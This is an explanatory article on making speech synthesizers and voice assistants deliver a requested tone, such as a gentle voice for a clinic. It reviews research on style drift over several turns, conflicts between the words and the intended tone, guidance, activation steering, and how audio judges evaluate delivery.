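Because the recognizer drops the caller's tone, a planner that reads only the transcript can mistake a tearful "Okay, thanks" for a satisfied one. The developer can run a separate model on the audio and add a note to the transcript, such as "the caller sounds frightened". "Unclear" should be an option, since a wrong guess may be worse than none. For example, the model might label a patient's naturally tense voice as frightened, and the patient might dislike being soothed during a routine request.

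An instruction to match the caller's emotion works for someone who is excited, but it gives a frightened patient a fast, high, tense voice instead of the steady one they need. Dindar and colleagues avoided this by writing a separate strategy for each emotion. A clinic can do the same with a few lines in the planner's instructions that assign "gentle" to frightened callers, "calm" to angry callers, and the usual voice to everyone else.

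Planners may also set a style too often. A language model that has a style field to fill on every line will tend to put something there. It might choose sadness or surprise, which the early version of the news assistant overused. A patient who hears "What's your date of birth?" in a sorrowful voice will wonder whether the assistant knows of bad news. Each extra tag also gives the synthesizer another chance to get the delivery wrong. The planner needs a "no change" option, and its instructions should describe this as the normal choice. For synthesizers whose voice shifts whenever an instruction is present, "no change" can mean sending the same plain instruction with every ordinary line.

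### Does the chosen style last?

A fitting delivery is of little use if the model drops it after a few replies. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) asked five speech-to-speech models to keep one speaking style throughout a conversation. The models were 2024 and 2025 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Live, Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2 mini. The study used ten styles, covering emotion, accent, volume and speed, and 100 everyday topics, such as how to fight off sleepiness. A simulated user gave the style instruction in its opening turn and then chatted until the model had replied four times.

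For comparison, the researchers tested a chain of GPT-5 mini and a Gemini synthesizer, in which the application sent the style to the synthesizer again with every reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that an emotion classifier labeled sad when the instruction was to speak sadly.

| System | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, style sent every time | 62 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
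| Gemini Live | 72 | 54 | 47 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 65 | 44 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 32 | 18 | 9 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 17 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini gave the best first reply but had almost completely lost the style by the fourth. The chain started lower but held steady. Sending the style again therefore doesn't make the synthesizer better at sadness, but it keeps its performance from declining over the conversation.

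Some styles faded more slowly. Gemini Live kept an Indian English accent perfectly and hardly lost its slow pace. Happy speech also lasted well, probably because these models already tend to sound happy. In the speed and volume tests, which specified no emotion, the classifier labelled between 52% and 94% of the replies happy, depending on the model. This is a bad default for the clinic, because an assistant that stops sounding gentle will probably drift towards cheerfulness.

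Lin and colleagues didn't test "gentle" or "serious", and the emotion classifier agreed only moderately with human listeners (Cohen's kappa was 0.48). A gentle delivery also combines several features, which may be harder to maintain than one. When GPT-4o had to speak slowly and with an Indian English accent, it did both in 88% of its second replies but only 59% of its fourth. Gemini Live stayed above 95%. Newer models such as GPT-Live may do better, but a developer would need to test them over several turns to find out.

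### The models remember the instruction and still drift

To test whether the models lost the style because they forgot the instruction, the researchers asked each one to repeat it before every later reply. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Live did so correctly at least 93% of the time, and almost always when the instruction was to sound sad. GPT-4o mini could still fail to sound sad after correctly repeating that instruction.

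The drift may be partly due to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of a conversation as it generates the next part. In Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention on an instruction to speak slowly fell from 8.6% in the first reply to 0.6% in the fourth. But attention spreads over more material as any conversation grows, so this fall doesn't prove that reduced attention caused the drift.

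Drift here is the average drop in score from the first reply to the later three, in percentage points. For sadness in GPT-4o mini, the later replies scored 53, 67 and 76 points below the first, an average of 65.3. Making the model repeat the instruction helped, even though it hadn't forgotten it.

| Model and style | Drift without reminder | Drift with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, sad | 65.3 | 30.3 |
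| GPT-4o mini, slow | 20.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, sad | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live, sad | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, sad | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The reminder nearly eliminated the loss of slow speech in GPT-4o mini and about halved the loss of sadness in both OpenAI models. It helped the other two models much less. It also adds an exchange before each reply, which would slow down a live call unless the developer could hide it.

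Moving the instruction to the system prompt reduced adherence. For sadness, adherence in the first reply was about 30 points lower in GPT-4o, 50 in GPT-4o mini and 20 in Step-Audio 2 mini than with the same instruction in the user's turn. This is a problem because developers would normally put a permanent style in the system prompt, and OpenAI tells them to put it there for GPT-Live. The clinic should at least compare both positions on the model it intends to use.

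### Restating the style at every turn

A chained system can keep its delivery consistent with little extra work if the application stores the current style and attaches it to every request to the synthesizer. If the planner, a language model, writes a new style prompt for each reply, "soft and calm" can become "warm and caring" and then "bright and friendly" over a few turns, even though each change looks reasonable. A safer design has the planner return only "keep" or the name of a new style, and the application supply the same tested wording for that style each time.

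The stored style also needs a rule for when it ends. A patient who was frightened at the start of the call may be calm while booking a taxi, and a hushed voice would then seem odd. The clinic could have the planner reconsider the style after each thing the patient says but change it only for a clear reason, so that the voice doesn't swing back and forth like the news assistant's.

With a speech-to-speech model, the developer has to put the reminder into the conversation itself, and a new style needs reminders as much as the original did. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to switch from anger to sadness in the second turn, 82% of its next replies sounded sad, but only 40% did two replies later.

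## What happens when the words conflict with the requested delivery?

An application can send the requested style with every reply, but the synthesizer also receives the words, which may suggest a different tone. Suppose a patient with a worrying biopsy result agrees to come in at three. The clinic's assistant replies, "Great! You're all set for three o'clock. Please bring someone with you, because the doctor wants to go through the biopsy result."

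The planner correctly specifies a gentle delivery. But "Great! You're all set" is a stock phrase for bookings of every kind, and people nearly always say it brightly, so the synthesizer may produce a bright delivery too. This is a text-tone conflict, in which the requested delivery differs from the emotion the words suggest.

### Why the words often win

Synthesizers learn from recordings of people whose tone mostly matches their words. People say "Great!" in a bright voice and "I'm so sorry" in a low one, and few recordings contain a soft, grave "Great!" Synthesizers therefore learn to predict tone from the text. A "cheerful" caption on a cheerful sentence adds little information, so a synthesizer can partly ignore captions and still predict its training recordings well.

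*ProsodyLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to match its delivery to the words without any style labels. The model was trained on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks. When a neutral quotation was followed by "He said in a high voice", the model spoke at a higher pitch than when the text mentioned a low voice. It also responded correctly to "quickly" and "slowly", and to "loudly" and "quietly". This suits audiobooks, but it works against a developer who wants a tone that the words don't suggest.

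*FlexiVoice* measured how much the words affected the delivery by requesting one emotion for a sentence that expressed another, such as a happy voice for "I'm so sad that it's raining outside." An emotion recognizer then labelled the speech. The table shows the percentage of 500 English samples that received each label.

| Synthesizer | Requested emotion, neutral words | Requested emotion, conflicting words | Emotion of the conflicting words |
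|---|---|---|---|
| Parler-TTS | 44.6 | 12.2 | 42.0 |
| PromptStyle | 43.8 | 14.0 | 33.6 |
| PromptTTS | 57.8 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| VoxInstruct | 70.6 | 17.8 | 41.2 |
| FlexiVoice before post-training | 72.4 | 39.4 | 30.6 |
| FlexiVoice after post-training | 97.4 | 89.4 | 6.6 |

The test used five emotions, so a synthesizer that ignored both the words and the request would match the requested emotion roughly 20% of the time. The first four systems did worse, and their speech matched the emotion of the words two to three times as often as the requested one.

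A synthesizer can also give a sentence the wrong emotion when nobody has requested a conflicting tone. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) found that IndexTTS2 sometimes produced a strong emotion that didn't fit the context, or even the opposite of the right one. Giving the synthesizer information about the context made this much rarer. Many voice assistants save time by sending each sentence to the synthesizer as soon as it is ready, so the synthesizer may not have that context. It might read "Great! You're all set for three o'clock" too cheerfully because it didn't receive the sentence saying that the appointment is for a biopsy.

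### How far apart the words and the voice are

Some conflicts are worse than others. In *CoCoEmo*, Wang and colleagues placed the words and the voice on the valence and arousal scales, each running from 0 to 1, and measured the distance between them:

*d* = √((*v*ₜ − *v*ₐ)² + (*a*ₜ − *a*ₐ)²)

Here *v*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the valence and arousal of the text, and *v*ₐ and *a*ₐ are those of the audio. The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41. The researchers classed distances below 10% of this maximum (0.14) as low, those above 30% (0.42) as high, and those in between as medium.

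In an example with invented values, "Great! You're all set" might have a valence of 0.9 and an arousal of 0.7, while a gentle delivery has a valence of 0.6 and an arousal of 0.3. The distance between them is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, which is high. The clinic's original line about the results is nearly neutral. If it had a valence of 0.5 and an arousal of 0.35, it would be only 0.11 from the gentle delivery.

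The test used 2,164 lines from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. A language-based model estimated the emotion of the words, and human annotators had already rated the voices. The synthesizers had to read each line with the emotion of the original voice. The table shows the average probability an emotion classifier gave that emotion.

| Synthesizer and control | Low distance | Medium | High |
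|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2, no request | 0.394 | 0.328 | 0.197 |
| CosyVoice2, written instruction | 0.649 | 0.566 | 0.436 |
| CosyVoice2, activation steering | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.504 |
| IndexTTS2, emotion vector | 0.671 | 0.632 | 0.667 |

Instructions such as "Say it in a happy tone" produced the right emotion less often as the distance between the text's emotion and the requested one grew. Compared with no request, the instruction raised the probability of the right emotion by about 0.26 at low distance and 0.24 at both medium and high distance. Conflicting text therefore seems to make the requested emotion less likely to begin with, without much weakening the instruction's effect. The three groups contain different sentences, so other differences between them may also have affected the results.

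IndexTTS2's emotion vector was much better at producing the requested emotion when the words conflicted with it. One possible reason is that CosyVoice2's speech language model, unlike IndexTTS2's, is built on a pre-trained text model, which may have given it stronger associations between words and moods.

### Exaggerating the request

*Cross-modal Consistency Guidance for Robust Emotion Control in Auto-Regressive TTS Models* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in CosyVoice2. With a neutral reference clip, a recognizer identified the requested emotion in 78.3% of the speech when the words expressed the same emotion, 46.0% when they expressed a different one, and 40.9% when the two emotions differed strongly.

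The synthesizer may not have caused all of this decline, because the same recognizer's accuracy also fell on human recordings, from 91.2% to 82.3%. Either the actors found conflicting lines harder to perform or the words influenced the recognizer.

To strengthen the request, the researchers adapted a technique called classifier-free guidance. The synthesizer runs twice at each step, once with the requested emotion and once with the emotion of the words. Each run gives every possible next audio token a score, and the system combines the scores:

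*L* = *L*_words + *w* (*L*_request − *L*_words)

When *w* is 1, the combined score is the score for the requested emotion. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the two runs. For example, suppose a token typical of soft speech scores 1.0 with the words' emotion and 2.0 with the requested one. If *w* is 2.5, its combined score is 1.0 + 2.5 × 1.0 = 3.5. A token typical of bright speech that scores 2.0 with the words' emotion and 1.5 with the requested one gets 2.0 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Raising *w* from 1 to 2.5 therefore increases the soft token's lead from 0.5 to 2.75.

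A language model first judges how strongly the emotions conflict. The system sets *w* to 1 if they agree, 2.5 if they differ and 3 if they differ strongly.

| Version of CosyVoice2 | Emotions agree | Differ | Differ strongly | Word error rate, differ strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 46.0% | 40.9% | 4.9% |
| With guidance | 78.3% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 9.8% |
| Retrained on guided speech | 81.5% | 57.9% | 49.7% | 4.1% |

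Guidance made the requested emotion easier for the recognizer to identify but doubled the word errors in the hardest cases. A clinic can't accept this if "three o'clock" becomes unclear. Human listeners rated emotional similarity to a human recording about the same with guidance (3.43 out of 5) as without it (3.44), and guidance lowered their naturalness rating from 3.60 to 3.31.

The retrained version was a better compromise. The researchers generated 25 readings of each text with different random seeds and guidance strengths, and scored them on intelligibility and emotion. They then trained the synthesizer to favor the best reading over the worst. The training included 20,000 texts paired with a contrasting emotion. Listeners rated this version at 3.67 for emotional similarity and 3.94 for naturalness, although the test used only 14 samples.

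Peng and colleagues also found that an emotional reference clip helped. When the clip was the human recording the synthesizer was supposed to match, accuracy was 63.7% in the strongest conflicts. A clinic wouldn't have a recording of every sentence it needs, and a general "gentle" clip would probably help less.

### Steering the synthesizer from inside

While a synthesizer works, each of its layers produces activations, which are lists of numbers representing what it has processed so far. Activation steering changes the delivery by adding another list of numbers to the activations, without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues calculated what to add by comparing emotional and neutral recordings:

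*v* = (average activation for the emotion) − (average activation for neutral speech)

They matched the recordings by speaker and, where possible, by sentence. The effect of the words therefore mostly cancels out in the subtraction, leaving a direction that represents the sound of the emotion. This makes the method well suited to a text-tone conflict. During synthesis, the system changes each chosen activation *h* to

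*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. It then rescales the result to the original length, so that steering changes the direction of the activation but not its size.

For example, suppose *h* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If *v* is (0, −1) and *α* is 3, the sum is (3, 1), with a length of about 3.16. Multiplying by 5 / 3.16 restores the original length and gives roughly (4.74, 1.58). Real activations in CosyVoice2 have hundreds of numbers, and the researchers steered them in two of its 24 layers.

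Steering had the clearest advantage over a written instruction when the emotion of the words was far from the requested emotion. In those cases, steering with *α* set to 6 raised the average probability of the requested emotion to 0.504, compared with 0.436 for the instruction. When the two emotions were close, the instruction did slightly better.

That advantage depends on a risky setting. The researchers consider values up to 4.5 stable and warn that 6 can sometimes make speech harder to understand. At a safer value of 3, steering reached only 0.332, well below the instruction. CosyVoice2's word error rate was 9.2% with neither control. Strong steering lowered it slightly, to 8.7%, while an instruction more than halved it, to 4.0%. In IndexTTS2, strong steering raised the rate from 5.1% to 6.6% in the high-distance group.

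Between 10 and 13 people rated the naturalness of the speech, and strong steering scored slightly higher than the instruction in the high-distance group (4.40 versus 4.23). They didn't rate whether the requested emotion came across, so the evidence for that comes entirely from automatic models.

Steering the speech language model barely changed how closely the voice resembled the intended speaker's. A possible explanation comes from synthesizers based on diffusion or flow matching. In *DUET*, Zhang, Cao and Wu (2026) found that the direction for emotion in these synthesizers is nearly at right angles to the direction for speaker identity, so moving along one should hardly affect the other. This separation may not always hold under strong steering. When Wang and colleagues used an earlier method to steer CosyVoice2's flow-matching decoder, the highest strength made the voice noticeably less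 similar to the speaker's.

A clinic that runs an open model could in principle make its own "gentle" steering direction from an actor's paired gentle and neutral recordings. The steering applies equally to the whole utterance, so it would soften both "Great!" and the sentence about the biopsy, as the clinic wants. But nobody in these studies tried a gentle direction, and developers who use a hosted service can't access the model's activations to steer them.

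### Training a synthesizer to resist the words

The large improvement in *FlexiVoice* came from changing the training. The researchers used pairs of recordings of the same person reading the same sentence with two different emotions. They gave the model an instruction that matched one recording and trained it to prefer that one. Because the words were identical, the model couldn't use them to choose.

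The researchers then gave the model sentences and reference clips whose emotions conflicted with the instruction. The model produced several readings each time, and training favoured those that expressed the requested emotion and kept the speaker's voice. A final stage trained it on more complicated instructions.

When the English text conflicted with the requested emotion, the share of speech with that emotion rose from 39.4% to 81.4% after training on the paired recordings, to 88.0% after training on deliberate conflicts, and to 89.4% at the end. Most of the improvement came before the training on conflicts. This fits the explanation that ordinary training data lacks contrast because it rarely includes the same sentence spoken in several tones.

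The final figure is probably too high, because the same emotion recognizer, emotion2vec, supplied both the training reward and the test score. On neutral Chinese text, FlexiVoice scored 99.8%, while the human recordings scored 61.6%. It's hard to believe that a synthesizer expresses emotion that much more clearly than people do. Listeners preferred FlexiVoice to its earlier version in most of the other English and Chinese tests, but the listening tests didn't include conflicting text.

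### Where a good plan goes wrong

Even if a planner chooses the right delivery for "Great! You're all set", the synthesizer might still read it brightly. In *When the Persona Contradicts the Line*, Park and Li (2026) tried to find where such plans fail. They wrote 150 test items in English and 150 in Japanese, each pairing one line with two personas, one that suits the words and one that conflicts with them.

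For example, a helpful stranger on a railway platform might say "You missed the tram by about ten seconds" to a commuter. In the conflicting version, a weary parent says the same sentence in a dark kitchen to a teenager who has come home long after curfew. The second reading should have lower arousal. For other items, the two readings should differ in valence.

Before generating any audio, the researchers decided which way the voice should shift in arousal or valence. An acoustic model then rated both readings, and an item counted as correct if the ratings differed in that direction. Guessing would score 50%. On pairs of human recordings, the model identified the labelled direction 99.6% of the time for arousal but only 83.1% for valence, so its valence ratings are less reliable.

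The pipeline had several steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read the persona and the line. It wrote a short phrase describing the delivery, chose eight emotion intensities and set a duration factor between 0.7 and 1.4.
2. A smaller model called QwenEmotion converted the phrase into its own set of eight intensities. The standard pipeline used these and ignored the planner's.
3. The synthesizer, IndexTTS-2.5, spoke the line using QwenEmotion's intensities and the planner's duration factor.

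The researchers checked the direction at four points. When checking the finished audio, they switched off the duration control to isolate the effect of the emotion settings.

| What they checked | How they scored it | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's phrase | Votes by a separate language-model jury | 84% | 98% |
| Planner's intensities | Fixed rule for each emotion | 86% | 89% |
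| QwenEmotion's intensities | Fixed rule for each emotion | 46% | 83% |
| Finished audio | Acoustic model | 55% | 66% |

The figures show that the planner usually chose the right direction, but the speech often failed to follow it. Park and Li warn against reading the drop from 98% to 66% in the English column as the share of correct plans lost between stages, because the scoring method changes from row to row. In the Japanese column, the figure rises from 46% to 55%, which couldn't happen if each row counted only the correct plans left from the row before.

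QwenEmotion is a likely cause of the problem in Japanese, where it got the direction of valence right only 37% of the time. It did reasonably well in English, so more of the problem there probably arose in a later stage.

### Pace did more than the emotion settings

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the pipeline. Every version below used the planner's duration factor unless the table says otherwise.

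| Version | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 65% | 74% |
| No duration control | 55% | 66% |
| No emotion settings | 61% | 74% |
| Neither | 53% | 69% |
| Planner's intensities sent directly | 68% | 79% |
| QwenEmotion retrained | 75% | 84% |
| QwenEmotion replaced by a new network | 66% | 89% |

In this pipeline, removing the duration control, a single number for pace, lowered the score by 8 points in English and 10 in Japanese, both statistically significant drops. Removing all eight emotion intensities did not change the English total or significantly change the Japanese one.

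The 69% score for English with neither control is unexpected. Both readings should have had the same words and neutral settings, so the score should be near 50%, as it is in Japanese. Tossing a coin 150 times would almost never produce 69% heads. The cause is unclear, but the standard English pipeline looks less impressive when compared with 69% instead of 50%.

Retraining QwenEmotion helped in both languages, but bypassing it gave no significant improvement. To make the training examples, the researchers synthesized each line with several emotion settings and looked for the mildest one that moved the voice far enough in the right direction. This is a sensible way to avoid theatrical speech, and a clinic could choose its own settings the same way.

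The new network used a method similar to activation steering. For each of about 30,000 acted recordings, the researchers took the synthesizer's internal representation and subtracted its representation of a neutral recording of the same sentence by the same speaker. The network learned to predict this difference from a written description, and the system added the prediction to the neutral voice. The network had the best English score but no overall gain in Japanese, where it scored 88% on arousal but only 53% on valence, which is close to guessing.

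People found the differences much harder to hear. Ten listeners in each language heard two readings of a line and matched them to the two situations. They judged 30 items, produced by the standard pipeline, the retrained version and the new network.

| Version | Correct judgments, Japanese | Correct judgments, English |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 64% | 62% |
| QwenEmotion retrained | 67% | 69% |
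| New network | 66% | 63% |

If an item counts as correct when most of its listeners were right, only the retrained English version did significantly better than chance, with 22 of 30 items correct. The test was too small to rank the versions. The new network scored 89% with the acoustic model but only 63% with people. The acoustic model can detect a shift too slight for many listeners to notice.

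A shift in the right direction may not be enough for the clinic. The gentle version of "Great! You're all set" passes this test if it sounds slightly less cheerful than the ordinary one. But the patient hears only the gentle version, which may still sound cheerful.

### Giving the synthesizer numbers

A language model can also specify the sound itself. In *BatonVoice* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model divides the line into segments of at least about a second. For each segment, it writes the average pitch, the loudness, how both change over the segment, and the brightness of the sound. Segments with more words imply faster speech. A synthesizer trained on such numbers then produces the audio.

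The planner's instructions give the speaker's normal values, including a pitch of 226 hertz and an energy of 0.008. For a gentle "Great! You're all set", the planner might lower the pitch by one semitone, to 213 hertz, and the energy to 0.006. The synthesizer doesn't need to receive the word "gentle", so its training captions didn't need to include that word. A developer can also read the plan and correct it.

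The synthesizer still receives the text, however, so "Great!" could brighten the voice in ways that the numbers don't cover. BatonVoice does not separately test sentences whose tone conflicts with the requested delivery. Its main test used sentences from a collection of emotional text, where the words probably matched the requested emotion.

In that test, a judge model identified the right emotion in 57.6% of BatonVoice's speech, compared with 48.6% for the best commercial competitor, Minimax-2.5-HD. BatonVoice's accuracy depended heavily on the planner and was only 29.8% when a small language model wrote the numbers. The 57.6% result used Gemini 2.5 Pro as both planner and judge, which may have raised the score.

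Human annotators were less favourable, preferring BatonVoice to Minimax only 30% of the time across 50 social situations, mainly because BatonVoice's speech was less fluent and natural. This was despite BatonVoice receiving the full description of the delivery, while Minimax received only an emotion label.

The published planner prompt would also need changing for a clinic, because it requires "outrageously exaggerated" values to make each emotion obvious. Exaggeration may help a judge recognize anger, but a gentle delivery needs small changes, and it isn't clear how well the synthesizer would follow them.

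### What a developer can do about it

Most developers of voice assistants can change the text and settings they send but not the synthesizer, so their best remedy is usually to rewrite the words.

| Stock phrase | Plainer wording |
|---|---|
| "Great! You're all set for three o'clock." | "I've booked you in for three o'clock." |
| "Perfect, thanks for confirming!" | "Thank you. I've noted that." |
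| "Awesome! Anything else I can help with today?" | "Is there anything else you need?" |

The plainer versions remove the cheerfulness without adding sympathy, so the voice can convey gentleness without the words conflicting with it. In the FlexiVoice tests, VoxInstruct produced the requested emotion 70.6% of the time with neutral words and 17.8% with conflicting ones. The two sets of sentences differ in other ways, but the gap is far larger than the gain from guidance or steering.

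Rewriting the text also solves a problem that a better synthesizer can't, because listeners combine the words with the voice, and older listeners in particular give the words a lot of weight. A patient about to discuss a biopsy may find "Great!" careless even if the voice is perfectly gentle.

The clinic can tell the planner to avoid exclamation marks and congratulatory phrases on grave calls. It can also have a language model compare the emotion of each reply with the requested delivery, as Peng and colleagues did, and send the reply back for rewording if the two differ strongly. This check delays a live answer, so it makes sense to reword stock phrases in advance. Rewording is harder when a doctor has approved the exact text or when the assistant must read out a fixed legal notice.

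If the wording can't change, the next option is to slow the speech. Many synthesizers accept a numeric speed or duration setting, and Park and Li's results suggest that it can convey part of the intended delivery when the emotion settings don't. A duration factor of 1.2 would slow the line about as much as the oncology clinicians slowed their speech. But pace alone isn't enough, because a slow "Great!" may still sound cheerful, or even sarcastic if it is slow enough.

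Changing the model is the most expensive option, and it makes sense only if conflicts are common and the clinic can't reword the lines that cause them. A team that runs an open synthesizer can try steering or retraining it. A team that uses a hosted one can look for a service that has explicit emotion settings or accepts a gentle reference clip. A useful test before switching is to have the new synthesizer read "Great! You're all set for three o'clock" and "I've booked you in for three o'clock" with the same gentle setting. If the first still sounds much brighter than the second, the clinic will have to keep rewriting such lines.

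## How can a developer check that the speech came out as requested?

A clinic with hundreds of lines can't have a person listen to every recording of each line. The developer can check some recordings automatically by measuring the sound, running an emotion classifier, or using an audio judge (a model that scores the delivery of recorded speech). Each method misses something a patient would hear.

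| Check | What it can detect in a gentle reading | What it can detect in a serious reading | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measurement | Slower, softer, lower speech | Lively pitch or a rushed pace | Whether the speaker sounds kind, bored or commanding |
| Emotion classifier | Low arousal, or obvious cheerfulness | Obvious cheerfulness or anger | Any quality without a label, including kindness |
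| Audio judge | A clear difference from a plain reading | A clear difference from a cheerful reading | Small differences, especially when the words suggest another tone |
| Human listeners | Kindness, or a hint of bad news | Sternness or indifference | Differences too slight for most people to hear |

### Measurements and emotion classifiers

Measuring the audio is the easiest check to run and to interpret. If the gentle version of the clinic's line has the same length, pitch and loudness as the plain version, the request probably had no effect. This isn't certain, because one clinician in the oncology study sounded more caring without changing her pitch or rate much. A serious reading is harder to confirm this way because it should measure about the same as an ordinary one, so the developer can only rule out a lively reading.

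Emotion classifiers are an unreliable check because most have no "gentle" or "serious" label, and they often fail on synthetic voices. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) tested classifiers trained on human recordings. Their accuracy dropped sharply on synthesized speech, even after human annotators had removed the clips that didn't clearly express the intended emotion. Accuracy fell for happy, angry and sad speech, although the training data had plenty of each. Jing and Laban tested an off-the-shelf audio classifier on a collection of acted human speech, and it did worse than guessing.

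Models that estimate arousal suit the clinic better, because a gentle reading should score lower on arousal than a plain one, whatever its label. Their valence estimates are less reliable, as the acoustic model in Park and Li's persona study showed.

Small differences in any automatic score may mean nothing. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) compared a score for consistency of style with the ratings of 32 expert listeners. When two clips had nearly equal scores, the listeners preferred the higher-scoring one only about half the time. When the scores differed by more than 0.1, they preferred it more than 80% of the time.

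### Audio judges rely heavily on the words

A developer can ask an audio judge in ordinary language whether the speaker sounds gentle, but its answer may be based on the words rather than the voice.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a test called LISTEN to answer the question in their paper's title, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the speaker's emotion. In some recordings, a speaker says neutral words such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice. In others, the words and voice agree, or they conflict, as in sarcasm. The rest contain only wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs.

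The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. The last column shows the score a model would get by always naming the most common emotion in that part of the test.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, audio only | 34.9 | 34.0 | 16.9 |
| Neutral words, audio and transcript | 41.7 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
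| Matching words, audio only | 37.6 | 36.6 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting words, audio only | 36.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Wordless sounds | 15.7 | 22.7 | 32.6 |

When the words were neutral, both models did better than guessing, so they picked up some emotion from the voice. But they labeled many emotional recordings neutral, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 14 points when it also received the transcript. When the words matched the voice's emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone, slightly more than from the audio. When the words conflicted with the voice, the models often answered "ridicule" or "frustration". They seem to have detected the conflict without identifying the speaker's emotion.

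The scores are low, but Chen and colleagues compare them only with guessing, and people might also find some of the recordings hard. The models date from 2025, and naming one emotion out of as many as ten is harder than noticing that a voice is soft. The tendency to answer "neutral" is still a problem for the clinic, because its line has neutral words and a judge with this tendency might approve both a serious reading and a cheerful one.

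### Models that register the tone but don't use it

These failures have at least two possible explanations. The tone of voice may be lost before it reaches the part of the model that answers, or the model may keep the tone but not use it. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examined four open audio models to distinguish between these explanations.

They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words in different tones, such as a question and a statement, or a happy and a sad reading. First they translated each model's internal state, at a late layer, into its own possible answers. This showed which tone the state favoured before the model replied. Then they compared the model's actual answers under three conditions: with the transcript alone, with the audio, and with the transcript plus a written note of the tone. The measure of how well the model used the audio was

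recovery = (*audio* − *transcript*) / (*transcript with note* − *transcript*)

where each term is the share of recordings of each tone that the model labelled correctly. With invented scores of 0.25 for the transcript, 0.45 for the audio and 0.75 for the transcript with a note, recovery is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. Hearing the voice helped the model less than half as much as reading a description of it.

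In eight of the 11 usable combinations of model and recordings, the model's internal state clearly carried the right tone, but in seven of those eight its answers used that information only partly. Three models recovered only 30 to 36% of the difference between questions and statements. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered none, because it answered "statement" every time unless a written note indicated otherwise. Two exceptions were Audio Flamingo 3, which recovered 92% on one set of acted emotions, and Phi-4, which lost most of the emotional information before it reached the language model.

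To test whether the stored tone could affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged pushed the internal state towards one tone, much as activation steering does in a synthesizer. The answers shifted in the expected direction in every usable case. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry recordings it labeled angry rose from 37% to 100%. But a strong enough push also made models mislabel some recordings of the opposite tone, so this isn't a way to build a better judge. The results show that the stored tone can affect the answer but normally has too little effect. None of the four models is commercial, so it isn't clear how far the explanation applies to Gemini or GPT judges.

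### When the words and voice conflict

Jing and Laban studied naturally occurring conflicts between voice and words in three collections of speech. They scored each recording by how large the conflict was, then checked whether GPT-audio, an OpenAI model, was more likely to name the wrong emotion when the score was higher.

In all three collections, when the model was given the audio, the odds of an error rose by a factor of 1.15 to 1.25 for each standard deviation of extra conflict. The effect is modest. If the model normally makes errors on 20% of recordings, a factor of 1.25 raises that to about 24%.

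The researchers think the model processes the voice but has trouble reconciling it with the words. Some of their evidence supports this. On the acted collection, adding the audio raised accuracy from 81% to 91% with the more detailed prompt, so the model was using the voice. On the spontaneous speech, however, conflict between voice and words increased errors about as much when the model received only the transcript (1.22) as when it also received the audio (1.20), so some of those sentences may have been hard to interpret. The effect of conflict was not statistically significant for the two other model families on the two collections where the researchers ran the same analysis.

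A judge may be less dependable on the clinic's line "Great! You're all set", where the synthesizer is also most likely to fail, so people should check lines like this.

### Why comparing two recordings helps

A judge's tendency to follow the words matters less if the developer plays it the same words twice. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama demonstrated this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) with a counterfactual audit, which changes only the user's tone and checks whether the judge's decision changes.

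They took 189 neutrally worded sentences, synthesized each in two contrasting emotions, and wrote one suitable spoken reply for each emotion. In the single test, the judge received one version of the user's sentence and chose between the two replies. In the paired test, it received both versions and matched them to the replies. Guessing would score 50% in either test. The table shows the percentage correct, with and without a prompt telling the judge to focus on the user's emotion and prosody.

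| Judge | Single | Single, with prompt | Paired | Paired, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.1 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

One likely reason the Gemini models improved is that a fixed preference for one reply cancels out when the judge has to use both. Suppose a judge gives reply B two points more than reply A because of its wording, and one point to whichever reply suits the user's voice. Reply A suits the angry version and reply B suits the sad one.

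- In the single test, the judge hears the angry version and gives A one point and B two, so it wrongly chooses B. It also chooses B for the sad version, which is correct, so it scores 50% overall.
- In the paired test, the correct matching gets 1 + 3 = 4 points and the wrong one gets 0 + 2 = 2. The preference for B adds two points to both totals, so the voice decides.

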